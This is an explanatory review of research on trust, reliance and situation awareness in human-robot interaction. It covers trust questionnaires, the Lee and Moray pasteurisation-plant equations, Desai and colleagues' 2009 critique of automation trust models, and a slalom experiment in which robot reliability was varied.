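# Trust and reliance in human-robot interaction: how interface, situation awareness, co-location and environment change models of trust in automation

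## What do trust, reliance and situation awareness mean, and how are they measured?

Research on trust in human-robot interaction studies why people hand work over to robots, when they take it back, and whether those choices suit the robot's abilities. It grew out of earlier research on automation, in which psychologists and engineers watched people run simulated process plants and use decision aids. They built models in which trust in a machine helps explain how much people use it. In 2009 the roboticists Munjal Desai, Kristen Stubbs, Aaron Steinfeld and Holly Yanco argued that these models leave out factors that matter for robots: how usable the interface is, whether the person is near the robot or far from it, how well the person knows what is happening around the robot, and how the surroundings change as the robot moves. Testing that argument requires defining "trust" carefully, because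 in everyday speech the word can mean either a feeling or an act.

### One operator, one robot

An operator stands outside a damaged building and steers a small tracked robot through it, using a joystick and the picture from the robot's camera. Driving a robot by hand from a distance is called *teleoperation*. She can also flip a switch to let the robot's software choose the path and drive. *Shared control* is between these two modes. She pushes the stick towards a doorway, and the software adjusts her command so that the robot doesn't hit the frame. The modes differ in *level of autonomy*, which is how much the robot decides and does without the person, from nothing to everything. *Control allocation* is how the driving is divided between her and the robot, and she may change it often as the robot moves through the building.

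*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual definition of *trust*, which is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For example, the operator wants a map of the building, cannot see around the next corner, and will lose both the robot and the map if the robot gets stuck under a beam.

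*Reliance* is the behaviour of letting the robot act, or following its advice, instead of acting alone. Lee and See distinguish it from trust with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, which is also the basis of their wider model of trust. Beliefs about the robot (for example, that it has stopped short of every wall so far) shape an attitude, which is trust. Trust shapes the intention to switch autonomy on, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Workload, situation awareness and self-confidence can all change reliance while trust stays the same.

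An operator may rely on autonomy she doesn't trust. For example, she may switch to it while half expecting a collision, because a second robot needs her attention or radio delay makes steering by hand hopeless. She may also trust the software to drive well but steer through a doorway herself, because the doorway is two metres away and the switch to autonomy is three menus deep. Lee and See mention similar cases, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. *Self-confidence*, a person's trust in their own ability to do the task by hand, can also keep an operator from using automation she trusts. A very good driver may rate the software highly but still steer by hand because she rates herself higher.

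*Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust and what the robot can do. Suppose the robot takes the correct turn eight times in ten, which is its *reliability*. If she expects ten out of ten, she overtrusts it, and if she expects five, she undertrusts it. *Misuse* is relying on automation more than its capabilities justify, and *disuse* is neglecting automation that is capable enough to rely on. Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

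An operator can have well-calibrated trust in a robot and still rely on it too much or too little. Suppose she accurately expects the robot to choose the correct turn eight times in ten, but she gets nine in ten when she drives by hand. If only the turns matter, she should drive. If she also has to search the video for survivors, it may be better to accept the extra wrong turn and let the robot drive while she searches. To judge whether she relied on the robot too much, a researcher therefore needs to know how well the robot drives, how well she drives, and how valuable her attention was for other tasks, but not how much she trusted the robot.

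Lee and See add two properties of trust, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An operator whose trust barely changes when the robot's capability changes greatly has poor resolution. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions or modes, as when an operator trusts the robot's steering but not its mapping. Both properties matter for robots that perform well in a corridor but badly on rubble.

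The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides *situation awareness* into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A robot's operator might perceive that the horizon in the camera picture is tilting, comprehend that the robot is climbing a heap of debris, and project that it will tip over if it keeps its heading. She can have all three levels of awareness for the robot's surroundings and none for her own, or the reverse. *Co-location* means that she and the robot share a space, so she can look at it directly. When they are apart, she depends on the interface. *Transparency* is how far that interface shows the robot's state, reasons, plans and uncertainty. The *operating environment* is the physical setting in which the robot works, including layout, light, obstacles and danger.

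Poor situation awareness need not lower trust. An operator who has missed the tilt may be perfectly content with the robot.

### Asking people

Trust is an attitude, so most researchers measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire, for both AI and robots, is a 12-item scale by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, usually dated to their 2000 journal article.

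Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, built their scale from words instead of a theory. Seven students of linguistics or English helped to collect and screen terms related to trust. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust, some thinking of people, some of automated systems and some of trust in general. Another 30 people compared 30 of the words in all 435 possible pairs. None of these studies presented participants with a particular machine. A cluster analysis, which groups words that people judge similar, yielded twelve groups, and each group became a statement, such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" or "The system is dependable". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

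The scale has some known defects. The 1998 report presents the items as coming from the word groups for trust in machines. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, point out that they in fact match the groups for trust between people, and the report's own diagrams agree with them. "Reliability" shares its group with "friendship" and "love", as it did when people were thinking of other people. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *Trust in Automation* (2025), noticed the same apparent mismatch. (The database, kept at George Mason University, scores questionnaires against a checklist of 13 good practices in scale development.)

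Researchers also disagree about whether the scale measures one thing or two. Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations around -0.95, and concluded that a single score was enough. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single factor fitted the answers poorly, and two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better. Razin and Feigh are less sure that this reveals two attitudes, since negatively worded items tend to cluster in such analyses whatever they measure. An operator may be confident in the robot's steering but wary of what it does near stairs, and averaging all twelve items would make this look like moderate trust. Reporting the trust and distrust scores separately would avoid this without adding any questions.

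*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues) found that the original scale skews answers towards the positive end, so a score above the midpoint is weak evidence that people trust a machine. Comparing scores between two conditions of the same experiment is probably safer, because the skew should affect both.

Yagoda and Gillan's 2012 questionnaire on trust in robots, the *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale*, has 37 statements about the make-up of the team, how the team works, the context, the task and the system. Several relate directly to the 2009 argument: "The physical environment is reliable", "The user interface is reliable", "Team situational awareness is dependable" and "The level of automation is reliable". Another covers signal and bandwidth. The scale scores 77 out of 100 on the HRI Scale Database's checklist, compared with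 46 for the Jian scale.

This breadth makes the trust score harder to interpret. If "the user interface is reliable" counts towards the score, a better interface raises "trust" by definition, even if the operator thinks no better of the robot. To learn whether the interface changes trust in the robot, a researcher would have to leave those items out of the total and compare them with the rest. The item on situation awareness also records only the operator's opinion, so an operator with a badly wrong picture of the building can still agree with it strongly.

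The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) covers moral trust as well as performance trust. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) wanted one short instrument to measure trust in people, robots and even animals. They and their colleagues asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms into groups that seemed natural, and five groups emerged. Performance trust consists of reliable and competent, and moral trust consists of ethical, transparent and benevolent. "Transparent" here means candid and doesn't refer to what an interface displays. The current version has 20 items of one to three words each, and respondents can mark any of them "Does Not Fit".

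Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, described a robot guiding people out of a burning office and let respondents reject items as inapplicable. The 21 people who rated the sincere and ethical items of the earlier MDMT judged an average of 34% of those items inapplicable to robots in general, compared with 7% among people who rated the capable and reliable items. Nearly half rejected "principled". The rejections changed when the scenario was a humanoid playing a game, so whether an item fits depends partly on the robot. Malle and Ullman themselves suggest that the performance items may be enough for something like a self-driving car, and the same presumably applies to a tracked robot in a ruin.

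They also report that the five subscales often correlate above 0.5 and usually reduce to two factors, though in one study each subscale responded most to information on its own topic. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) notes that the validation relied on sentences describing a robot's behaviour, so the results may not carry over to people interacting with a robot.

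| Do the items cover... | Jian scale | HRI Trust Scale | MDMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| the machine's performance? | yes | yes | yes |
| its honesty or intentions? | yes | no | yes |
| the user interface? | no | yes | no |
| the physical environment? | no | yes | no |
| situation awareness? | no | yes, the team's | no |

A trust scale with no items on the interface or the surroundings cannot, by itself, show that they matter. An operator who rates "the system is reliable" a 3 may be blaming the path planner, a camera that shows her too little, or a floor that no robot could cross. An experimenter can test the camera's effect by changing only the camera and checking whether the score changes, but she has to think of the camera first. Researchers who mostly vary reliability and then use the Jian scale will mostly find that reliability matters.

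Razin and Feigh's review shows how scattered the measuring has been. In 173 experiments published up to June 2021 they counted 62 different questionnaires. Twelve of these turned up in nearly half of the experiments, with the Jian scale alone in 22%, while a third of the experimenters wrote their own. About an eighth used a single question. Another eighth used two, most often following John Lee and Neville Moray in asking about trust in the automation and about self-confidence. Of the 62 questionnaires, 24% came with no check of reliability or validity at all. ("Reliability" here is the psychometrician's term for consistent answers, not the robot's success rate.)

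Razin and Feigh find a fair amount of agreement behind the different names. They sort the contents of the better-tested questionnaires into ten shared factors. Trust in the machine's capability appears in 19 of the 25 questionnaires, and a sense that the machine understands the shared task appears in 12. There is less agreement on how the factors affect one another, and 15 of the 29 links they examined rest on a single source. They deliberately left out the environment and the robot's own properties because they wanted to cover only what goes on in the person's head, so the agreement they found is not evidence for or against the 2009 criticism.

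### Watching, freezing and adding up

Experimenters can measure reliance without a questionnaire by logging which mode the operator chose, how long she stayed in it, and when she took back manual control. The log is objective and doesn't interrupt her, but it doesn't record her reasons. Ten mode switches in one run might come from growing doubt, or from skill at picking the right mode for each stretch of corridor. Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust. Even people's stated intention to use a system, which is not yet actual use, follows trust only in part. Razin and Feigh put the partial correlation between general trust and intention to use at 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

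Calibration is harder to measure because it compares trust with performance, and the two are usually measured in different units. There is no clear way to tell whether a 5 on a seven-point scale is too much trust for a robot that gets 80% of its turnings right. The Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which Kristin Schaefer developed for robots, comes closer because respondents estimate the percentage of the time that the robot will do something. If the operator answers 90% and the log shows 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Most other questionnaires can show whether trust rose or fell with performance, but not whether the level of trust matched the robot's performance.

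The classic test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions covering the three levels, such as how far the robot is from the nearest wall, why it has stopped and whether the battery will last for the way back. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation, so operators get no credit for being confident but wrong. SAGAT covers only what the experimenter thought to ask, it relies on memory, and the pauses may teach the operator what to watch for. It is also hard to use with real robots, because the experimenter can stop the robot but cannot freeze surrounding conditions such as smoke.

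Workload is worth measuring too, because it can push people to use autonomy whatever they think of it. The standard tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After the task, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original procedure, they also compare these factors in pairs and choose which mattered more, and their choices are used to weight the ratings. Many researchers skip that step and take the plain average. Both methods give one score for the whole run, which can hide a short spike in workload, such as thirty seconds of panic at a stairwell during an otherwise easy half hour, even though the operator may have handed over control in those thirty seconds.

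## What do the standard models say, and what do they leave out about robots?

The models that Desai and colleagues criticised in 2009 began with experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray, at the University of Illinois, studied how people supervising a partly automatic process decide when to run it by hand. Participants had to pasteurise as much liquid as they could without overheating it. They could control the pumps and the heating themselves or leave any of them to an automatic controller, and switch back and forth. Each trial lasted six minutes, and participants rated their trust in the automation as they went along.

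### Trust in a pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray deliberately introduced faults that made a controller deliver more or less than its setting. Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted Lee and Moray's equations for fighter cockpits in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, list four sizes of fault, averaging 15, 20, 30 and 35% of the setting with random variation around each. Some faults passed quickly and others continued. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. In the first, the effects of both kinds of fault spread over several trials. Under a continuing fault, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then began to recover although the fault remained. Lee and See explain that trust declines until operators understand a continuing fault and learn to work around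 it. They also report that a fault in one controller did not lower trust in other, independent controllers.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Leaving out random error and multiplying out the brackets, it is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and t counts trials. P is performance, as a percentage of the best that the operator and the automation could achieve together. F is the size of the fault, coded 0 for no fault and 1 to 4 from smallest to largest. The first term carries 57% of the previous trial's trust into the present trial, which gives trust its inertia. Lee and Moray found that trials further back didn't help to predict trust.

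If the plant has been running steadily at 80% of its best with no faults, the equation predicts that trust settles at 9.1. A fault of code 3 that lasts for one trial and does not reduce output lowers trust to 6.9, and trust then recovers to 8.7, 8.9 and 9.0 over the next three trials. If the fault continues, trust falls further, to 6.5, 6.3 and 6.2, and levels off near 6.0. In the first trial, the fault lowers trust as much as a 36-point fall in performance would. The equation therefore predicts that operators will trust a faulty controller less even if they have kept the plant's output up themselves.

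The equation describes changes in trust better than levels. With performance steady at 100 and no faults, predicted trust settles at 11.4, above the top of the scale. The equation also has no term for learning, so trust can recover under a continuing fault only if performance improves. A lasting gain of ten points in performance eventually adds about 1.1 points of trust.

To predict how much people use the automation, Lee and Moray also needed self-confidence. Their 1994 equation for control allocation has this form:

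A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a [T(t) − S(t)] + b B + random error

A is the share of control that the operator leaves to the automation, S is self-confidence, and B is the operator's standing bias for or against automation. The weights φ, a and b set how much each part counts. The term in square brackets is the most important. People lean towards the automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and towards manual control when they don't. The φ term gives the allocation its own inertia, in addition to that of trust.

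In an example with invented weights, φ is 0.5, each point of trust minus self-confidence adds five percentage points, and bias adds 25. An operator with a trust of 7 and a self-confidence of 5 eventually leaves 70% of the control to the automation. If her trust then drops to 3 and stays there, she leaves it 50% in the next trial, then 40%, then 35%, approaching 30%. Anyone who looked only at the first trial after the drop would conclude that she was indifferent between manual and automatic control, when she already trusted herself a good deal more than the automation.

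Lee found that the model explained from 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three controllers. That is a very good fit for human behaviour, but it reflects habit and individual bias as well as trust, so the figures don't measure the effect of trust alone. In a third experiment, the model still worked under different fault conditions, and the biases it assigned to individuals matched their general attitudes to automation. In a fourth, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

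Other researchers have had mixed results using the difference between trust and self-confidence to predict reliance. In another simulated pasteurisation plant, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000) found that this difference was the only predictor of reliance on the automation. But Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh (2000), who worked with a higher level of automation, did not find the same pattern. In their experiment, trust varied with the properties of the system, while self-confidence varied with the operators' own traits and experiences. Many robots offer several levels of autonomy, so an equation fitted at one level may fail at another.

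### From equations to diagrams

Victor Riley, another human-factors researcher, drew a diagram in which trust, self-confidence, workload and risk affect reliance directly, while factors such as the operator's skill and fatigue and the machine's accuracy affect it indirectly. He proposed an early version in 1989 and later tested parts of it. According to Raeth and Reising's summary of his 1994 experiments, people relied less on automation when errors could have severe consequences and the automation had already proved unreliable, but danger had no effect on trust until after the second failure. His results also support the idea that people switch automation off quickly when it fails and switch it back on slowly when it recovers. Lee and See note that some of his participants kept relying on faulty automation because they had learned about the fault in advance.

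In the broadest of the standard models, Lee and See sort the information on which people base their trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. The operator from the damaged building might trust her robot because it has taken the last twenty turnings correctly, because she knows that it measures distances with a laser and the air is clear, or because the manufacturer designed it for collapsed buildings. If smoke then drifts into the corridor, she can tell from what she knows about the laser, but not from the robot's record, that it may start making mistakes.

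The plant experiments give some support to these distinctions. When participants rated their trust on separate scales, changes in the plant's performance mainly affected the performance ratings, while a fault affected the process ratings most.

Researchers agree less about the order in which the three develop. Bonnie Muir expected trust in a machine to grow as trust between people often does, from predictable behaviour to faith. But in 1996 she and Moray found that faith came first. Lee and See attribute this to a written description of the automation's purpose, which gave operators a basis for faith before they had seen the machine work. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the 1996 study with a simulated pasteuriser in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), but found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Lee and See's model can accommodate either result because it treats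 performance, process and purpose as kinds of information that people may receive in any order.

The model is also a loop. A display gives the operator information about the automation, which shapes her beliefs, then her trust, her intention and her reliance. Her reliance determines what she sees next. If she switches off the robot's autonomy, she no longer sees how well it would have driven, so she has little chance to correct her distrust. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in the plant's controllers did not fully recover after the controllers became more reliable. By contrast, people can still watch automation that only gives information, such as a target-detection aid, while ignoring its advice.

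Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. One operator trusts the autonomy slightly more than another does, switches it on, sees it do well and trusts it more. The other drives by hand and learns nothing about it. After an hour, they may seem to have quite different attitudes to robots.

### The argument of 2009

Desai and colleagues reviewed this research in *Creating Trustworthy Robots* and asked how much of it would apply to robots. They argue mainly by comparing the machines that psychologists had studied with the robots that people were beginning to use, though they also include a survey about automated parking.

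The earlier experiments used machines without bodies, such as simulated pumps and decision aids, which, unlike robots, cannot get stuck under a beam or run over someone's foot. An unexpected movement may be enough to make people unwilling to use a robot. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions a military robot called SWORD that was sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe.

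The earlier machines also did one task each, and they could do all of it. Without the faults, Lee and Moray's controllers could have run the pumps for a whole trial. A search robot drives, builds a map and looks for survivors, and it may be good at one of these and bad at another. It may drive itself down a corridor but be unable to open the door at the end. The operator then has to take over, and a log of her mode changes looks the same as if she had lost trust in the robot.

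In the laboratory, the experimenter set the automation's reliability, often as a fixed percentage or a fault scheduled for a particular trial. A robot's reliability depends on noisy sensors and the ground it drives over, so it changes as the robot moves and nobody knows its exact value. The operator also has more choices. Besides manual and automatic control, a robot may have shared control and several other levels of autonomy, and a single percentage for "automatic" doesn't distinguish between them.

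Desai and colleagues concluded from these differences that a model for robots needs to include the interface, situation awareness, the operator's distance from the robot and the operating environment. They redrew the loop of trust and control to include these factors. In it, the user's trust and self-confidence determine how she divides control with the robot. She learns about the resulting performance through an interface, after a lag, and adjusts her trust and self-confidence to what she sees.

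This example uses invented numbers to show what the extra steps in the loop do. The operator's trust is 7 and her self-confidence is 5, so she leaves 70% of the driving to the robot, as in the settled values from the earlier example. In a clear corridor, the robot and the operator each get 80% of their moves right, so together they make 20 errors in every 100 moves. The operator sees only 10 of them because the interface reveals half of all errors.

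The robot now drives onto rubble and its success rate falls to 60%. We assume hers stays at 80%. With control still divided 70 to 30, the pair make 34 errors in 100 moves, 28 by the robot and 6 by her. Because of the lag, she still sees results from the corridor and changes nothing. When the results from the rubble arrive, she sees only 17 of the 34 errors, so performance seems to have dropped by 7 points when it has dropped by 14. If her trust falls by one point for every ten points of decline she sees, it drops to 6.3 and she leaves the robot 63% of the driving. With an interface that showed every error, her trust would have fallen to 5.6 and the robot's share to 56%.

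In this example, the environment affected how well the robot drove, and the interface affected what the operator noticed. The example left out that a poor interface also makes her worse at driving, because she drives by looking at the same camera picture. If it lowered her own success rate on the rubble to 60%, she would have no reason to take control back, and her trust, which looked 7 points too high, would lead her to a sensible choice. Improving the camera may therefore lead people to use autonomy less, even though they think no worse of the robot.

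### How far the criticism holds

Robots and earlier automation differ less sharply than they seem to. The research that Lee and See reviewed in 2004 already included a study of a teleoperated robot, in which trust and self-confidence were critical factors, as well as studies of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and route advice for drivers. An aircraft, like a robot, has a body, and it flies in changing weather. Describing earlier automation as disembodied machines doing a single task in a stable setting fits the laboratory experiments behind the equations, but not the whole field.

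The criticism is mostly right about Lee and Moray's equations, which have no term for the interface, distance, situation awareness or the surroundings. Leaving these out would be defensible if operators always knew how well things were going, because anything that matters about a camera or a heap of rubble would arguably affect performance or cause a fault sooner or later, and the equations include both. Operators in the plant more or less did know, since the readings were on the screen in front of them, but the robot's operator in the example saw 17 of the 34 errors. To apply the equations to her, a researcher would have to replace performance with performance as she perceives it, and would need the missing factors to explain how actual performance shapes that perception.

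Raeth and Reising ran into this problem in 1998 when they applied the plant equations to an attack aircraft. They kept Lee and Moray's coefficients and added danger. In their version, danger limits how far a pilot's trust can recover after a fault, which makes the pilot less likely to use the automation. But danger also lowers self-confidence, which has the opposite effect, and they had little evidence on how strong either effect should be. They also considered letting danger raise self-confidence in some pilots, after seeing an interview with a stunt performer who felt calm only while doing stunts.

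Raeth and Reising tried the model on a simulated three-hour mission in which the pilot's decision aid failed twice over enemy territory. The model predicted that an experienced pilot would leave 29% of the workload to the automation during the first failure and 14% during the second, while an inexperienced pilot would leave 41% and 34%. No pilots took part, and the difference between the two comes largely from weights that Raeth and Reising chose themselves. The time scale is also a problem, because Lee and Moray fitted their coefficients to six-minute trials and the simulation applied them every 12 seconds. It also applied them to a weighted average of past values instead of the last value alone. Raeth and Reising acknowledge that keeping the original interval would have made the results more accurate. They also point out that their model assumes pilots detect the size of every fault perfectly,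 and that a pilot with poor situation awareness might miss a hazard altogether, so that it would not affect the pilot's trust. They did not include this possibility in their equations. Desai and colleagues made a similar point about robots eleven years later.

The best counterexample to the criticism is a model from 2006. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, start from a mathematical theory of how people deliberate, in which a preference builds up over time and becomes a decision when it crosses a threshold. In their version an operator has a belief about how capable the automation is. While she can observe it, the belief moves towards the truth:

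new belief = old belief + b₁ × (true capability − old belief)

The parameter b₁ represents the transparency of the interface. When an operator has switched the automation off and cannot observe it, her belief about it drifts back to its starting point. Trust follows belief with some inertia, and self-confidence has a similar equation. Three years before the 2009 paper, a quantitative model of reliance already had one parameter for the interface and another for whether people can see the automation working when they aren't using it.

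It is a limited kind of interface, though. Suppose that the robot's true capability is 80 and the operator believes it is 50. With b₁ at 0.5, her belief rises to 65 and then to 72.5. With b₁ at 0.1, it rises only to 53 and then to 55.7. Either way it approaches 80, as long as she keeps watching and the robot doesn't change. In this equation a bad interface slows her learning but cannot mislead her. But an interface that hid half of the robot's errors would leave her believing its capability was 90 for as long as she used it. b₁ also has no effect on how well she drives by hand. Both effects are hard to ignore when the operator steers by camera, but Gao and Lee had less need for them because they were writing about supervisory control, in which the operator's main job is to choose between modes.

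The criticism applies more strongly to Riley's diagram than to Gao and Lee's model. The diagram includes risk and workload, and rubble or a bad camera might act through them, but it omits the interface and the operator's location. It also has no numbers, so researchers can't use it to work out how much a worse camera should matter.

Lee and See leave out much less. Their diagram has a display between the automation and the operator, and a context that affects both what the operator does and how well the automation works. Weather and poor maintenance are their examples of things that affect how well it works. They devote a whole part of the review to displays and report, for instance, that more realistic images increased people's trust in and reliance on an aid that pointed out targets. They advise designers to show operators how the automation's past performance has depended on the situation.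 The diagram includes workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation among the influences on reliance, but situation awareness appears only in the text.

Lee and See even touch on distance, though indirectly. They cite a boiler operator whom the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed after computers had taken over the controls. The operator used to judge the boiler by its sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable working away from them. Lee and See use the example to show that trust depends on many cues, some of them subtle. It illustrates co-location equally well, but they don't treat being near the machine as a separate factor, and their model doesn't cover what happens when a person moves from the boiler room to a control room.

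Criticism of Lee and See's model therefore has to be about detail and measurement. The model has a box marked "context", but it doesn't specify whether dim light lowers trust directly, only by making the robot drive badly, or not at all. Lee and See acknowledged that little research had addressed how to support appropriate trust when a changing context affects what the automation can do. The measurements that did exist often differed between systems. Estimates of the reliability below which trust falls quickly ranged from 60% to 90%, and Lee and See concluded that no single level would suit all automation. Given this much variation among decision aids and simulated plants, there is little reason to expect such figures to apply unchanged to a tracked robot.

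*Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a later review of 127 studies from 2002 to 2013, takes more account of circumstances. It organises the findings into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with automation. A robot's surroundings and the operator's distance from it would fit into the situational layer. But placing a factor in a layer doesn't establish its effect, so a researcher who wants to predict what an operator will do when the lights fail still needs to run experiments under that condition.

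### Are robots really different?

Desai and colleagues listed differences between robots and other automation, but Hancock and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that such differences need not affect trust. They accepted that robots move around, sometimes look like people or animals, and often act at a distance. These features might change how people trust robots, but this still had to be demonstrated, and few if any researchers had directly compared trust in robots with trust in automation at the time. Hancock and colleagues suggested instead starting from the assumption that the two kinds of trust are basically alike, and revising it as evidence comes in.

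Their own meta-analysis could not settle the matter because it deliberately excluded studies of decision aids. It found that a robot's performance influenced trust more than the environment did. Some of the same researchers published a companion meta-analysis on automation in general, Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016), *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*. Comparing the two gives weak evidence, because the underlying studies differ in their tasks, participants and questionnaires as well as in the kind of machine. If the comparison showed that interfaces mattered more for robots, the reason might be that robot researchers had tested worse interfaces.

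Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000) directly compared trust in automation with trust in people. Some participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and others could hand it to what they thought was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what participants believed about their partner. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when the partner's performance declined. But only the participants who thought they were dealing with a person were influenced by how trustworthy they believed they seemed to their partner.

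The same could be done with robots. One group would supervise software that steers a real robot through a building, and another would supervise the same software moving a marker across a floor plan. The errors, displays and payment at stake would be identical for both groups. If the first group trusted the software less, or took control back sooner, the robot's physical presence would be the likely cause.

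A null result in that experiment would count against the idea that people have a special attitude to robots, but it would be much weaker evidence against Desai and colleagues' argument. Most of their factors are conditions in which people use robots, such as a narrow camera view, a long distance between the operator and the machine, or ground that changes every few metres. Giving both groups identical displays would remove the kind of difference they thought important. Someone running a remote pumping station through a bad video link might have the same trouble as the robot's operator, and a model that included the video link would be better for both. Experiments that keep the robot and its reliability fixed and change one condition at a time would therefore be more useful for testing their argument.

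## What happens to trust when a robot's reliability rises and falls?

A robot's surroundings can change how much people trust it by changing how well it works. Cameras work poorly in the dark. Laser scanners measure the distance to whatever reflects their beam, so they may fail to detect a glass door or may register a mirror as a corridor. Clutter hides the landmarks the software uses to locate the robot, and in a building with several identical corridors, the software may place the robot in the wrong one. The tracked robot in the damaged building could meet all of these problems within ten minutes, so its reliability would rise and fall during a single run.

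Experimenters can imitate bad surroundings by interfering with a robot's sensor. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people steered a simulated robot through a disaster scene to a victim and back. For 30 seconds of each trial, the experimenters added noise to the laser's distance readings, which made the robot's own navigation worse. Participants could see the noise on their map. For half of them, the robot could change modes by itself as well as on command, and this group's trust rose over the five trials despite the noise in each one. Participants rated their trust only at the end of each trial, so the ratings don't show whether it dipped during those 30 seconds.

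### A slalom with wrong turns

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) followed up the 2009 argument by Desai, Steinfeld and Yanco with an experiment on a real robot. Participants sent the robot through a slalom course that they could see only through its camera. The course consisted of boxes, each with a label such as "turn right" or "U turn" for the operator and a machine-readable code that supposedly let the robot find its own way.

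Participants could switch at any time between an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which they drove and the software provided some protection against accidents. Nobody could drive entirely by hand, so the log of mode changes records choices between more and less autonomy.

The researchers wanted participants to need the robot's autonomy to finish in time, so they made the task demanding. Participants had to finish quickly, avoid hitting anything, pass each obstacle on the correct side and keep up with a secondary task. According to Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, pay on this course depended on time, the number of hits, wrong turns and the secondary task, so participants lost money if the robot took a wrong turn.

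The researchers programmed the robot to take wrong turns at certain points, and to participants it looked as though the robot had misread a code. Immediately after each error, a spoken message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. Reliability dropped early in some runs, midway through others and late in others, and the order of the runs varied between participants. Participants filled in the Jian scale at the end of each run.

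Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that drops in reliability reduced trust after the run most when they came in the middle or at the end. Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant predicts a similar pattern, because the effect of an early fault has time to fade.

A questionnaire at the end of a run may also exaggerate the effect of whatever happened last. Yanco reports that in a 2013 version of the experiment, which collected trust ratings during the run, early drops in reliability had a separate effect that questionnaires after the run could hide. *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?*, which used a simulated college campus, also found that a mistake at the beginning had a significant effect on trust. The plant equation gives first impressions no special weight, so it would need another term if this result holds up.

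Switching also depended on when reliability dropped. A drop in the middle of the run led to more mode changes, and participants took twice as long to leave autonomy as they did after an early drop. Perhaps participants who had just watched the robot take several correct turns were more likely to treat the first wrong one as a fluke. According to Chiou and colleagues' summary of the slalom research, people waited longer to return to autonomy after the robot recovered than they had waited to leave it. Riley's experiments suggest the same pattern, so this is one of the findings from earlier automation that seems to apply to robots.

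Drops in the robot's reliability also changed how well participants thought they themselves had done. This is harder to reconcile with the plant studies. Lewis and colleagues point out that in two studies from 2000, by Lewandowsky's group and by Moray's, changes in the automation's reliability did not affect operators' self-confidence. The measures differ, since someone can think she did badly on a run and still feel confident in her driving. But in the slalom, the robot's errors and the participant's counted toward the same running total and the same pay, which may have made it hard for participants to separate their own errors from the robot's.

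Desai and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how closely each factor is associated with trust while accounting for the others. They included factors related to the robot, the person and the scenario, and found that trust was more closely associated with participants' own actions than with the robot's performance, which is surprising if trust is a judgement about the robot. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers had fixed most of the robot's behaviour in advance, while participants were free to drive well or badly. A factor that varies little between runs can't explain much of the variation in trust. The association may also arise because people who distrust the robot act differently.

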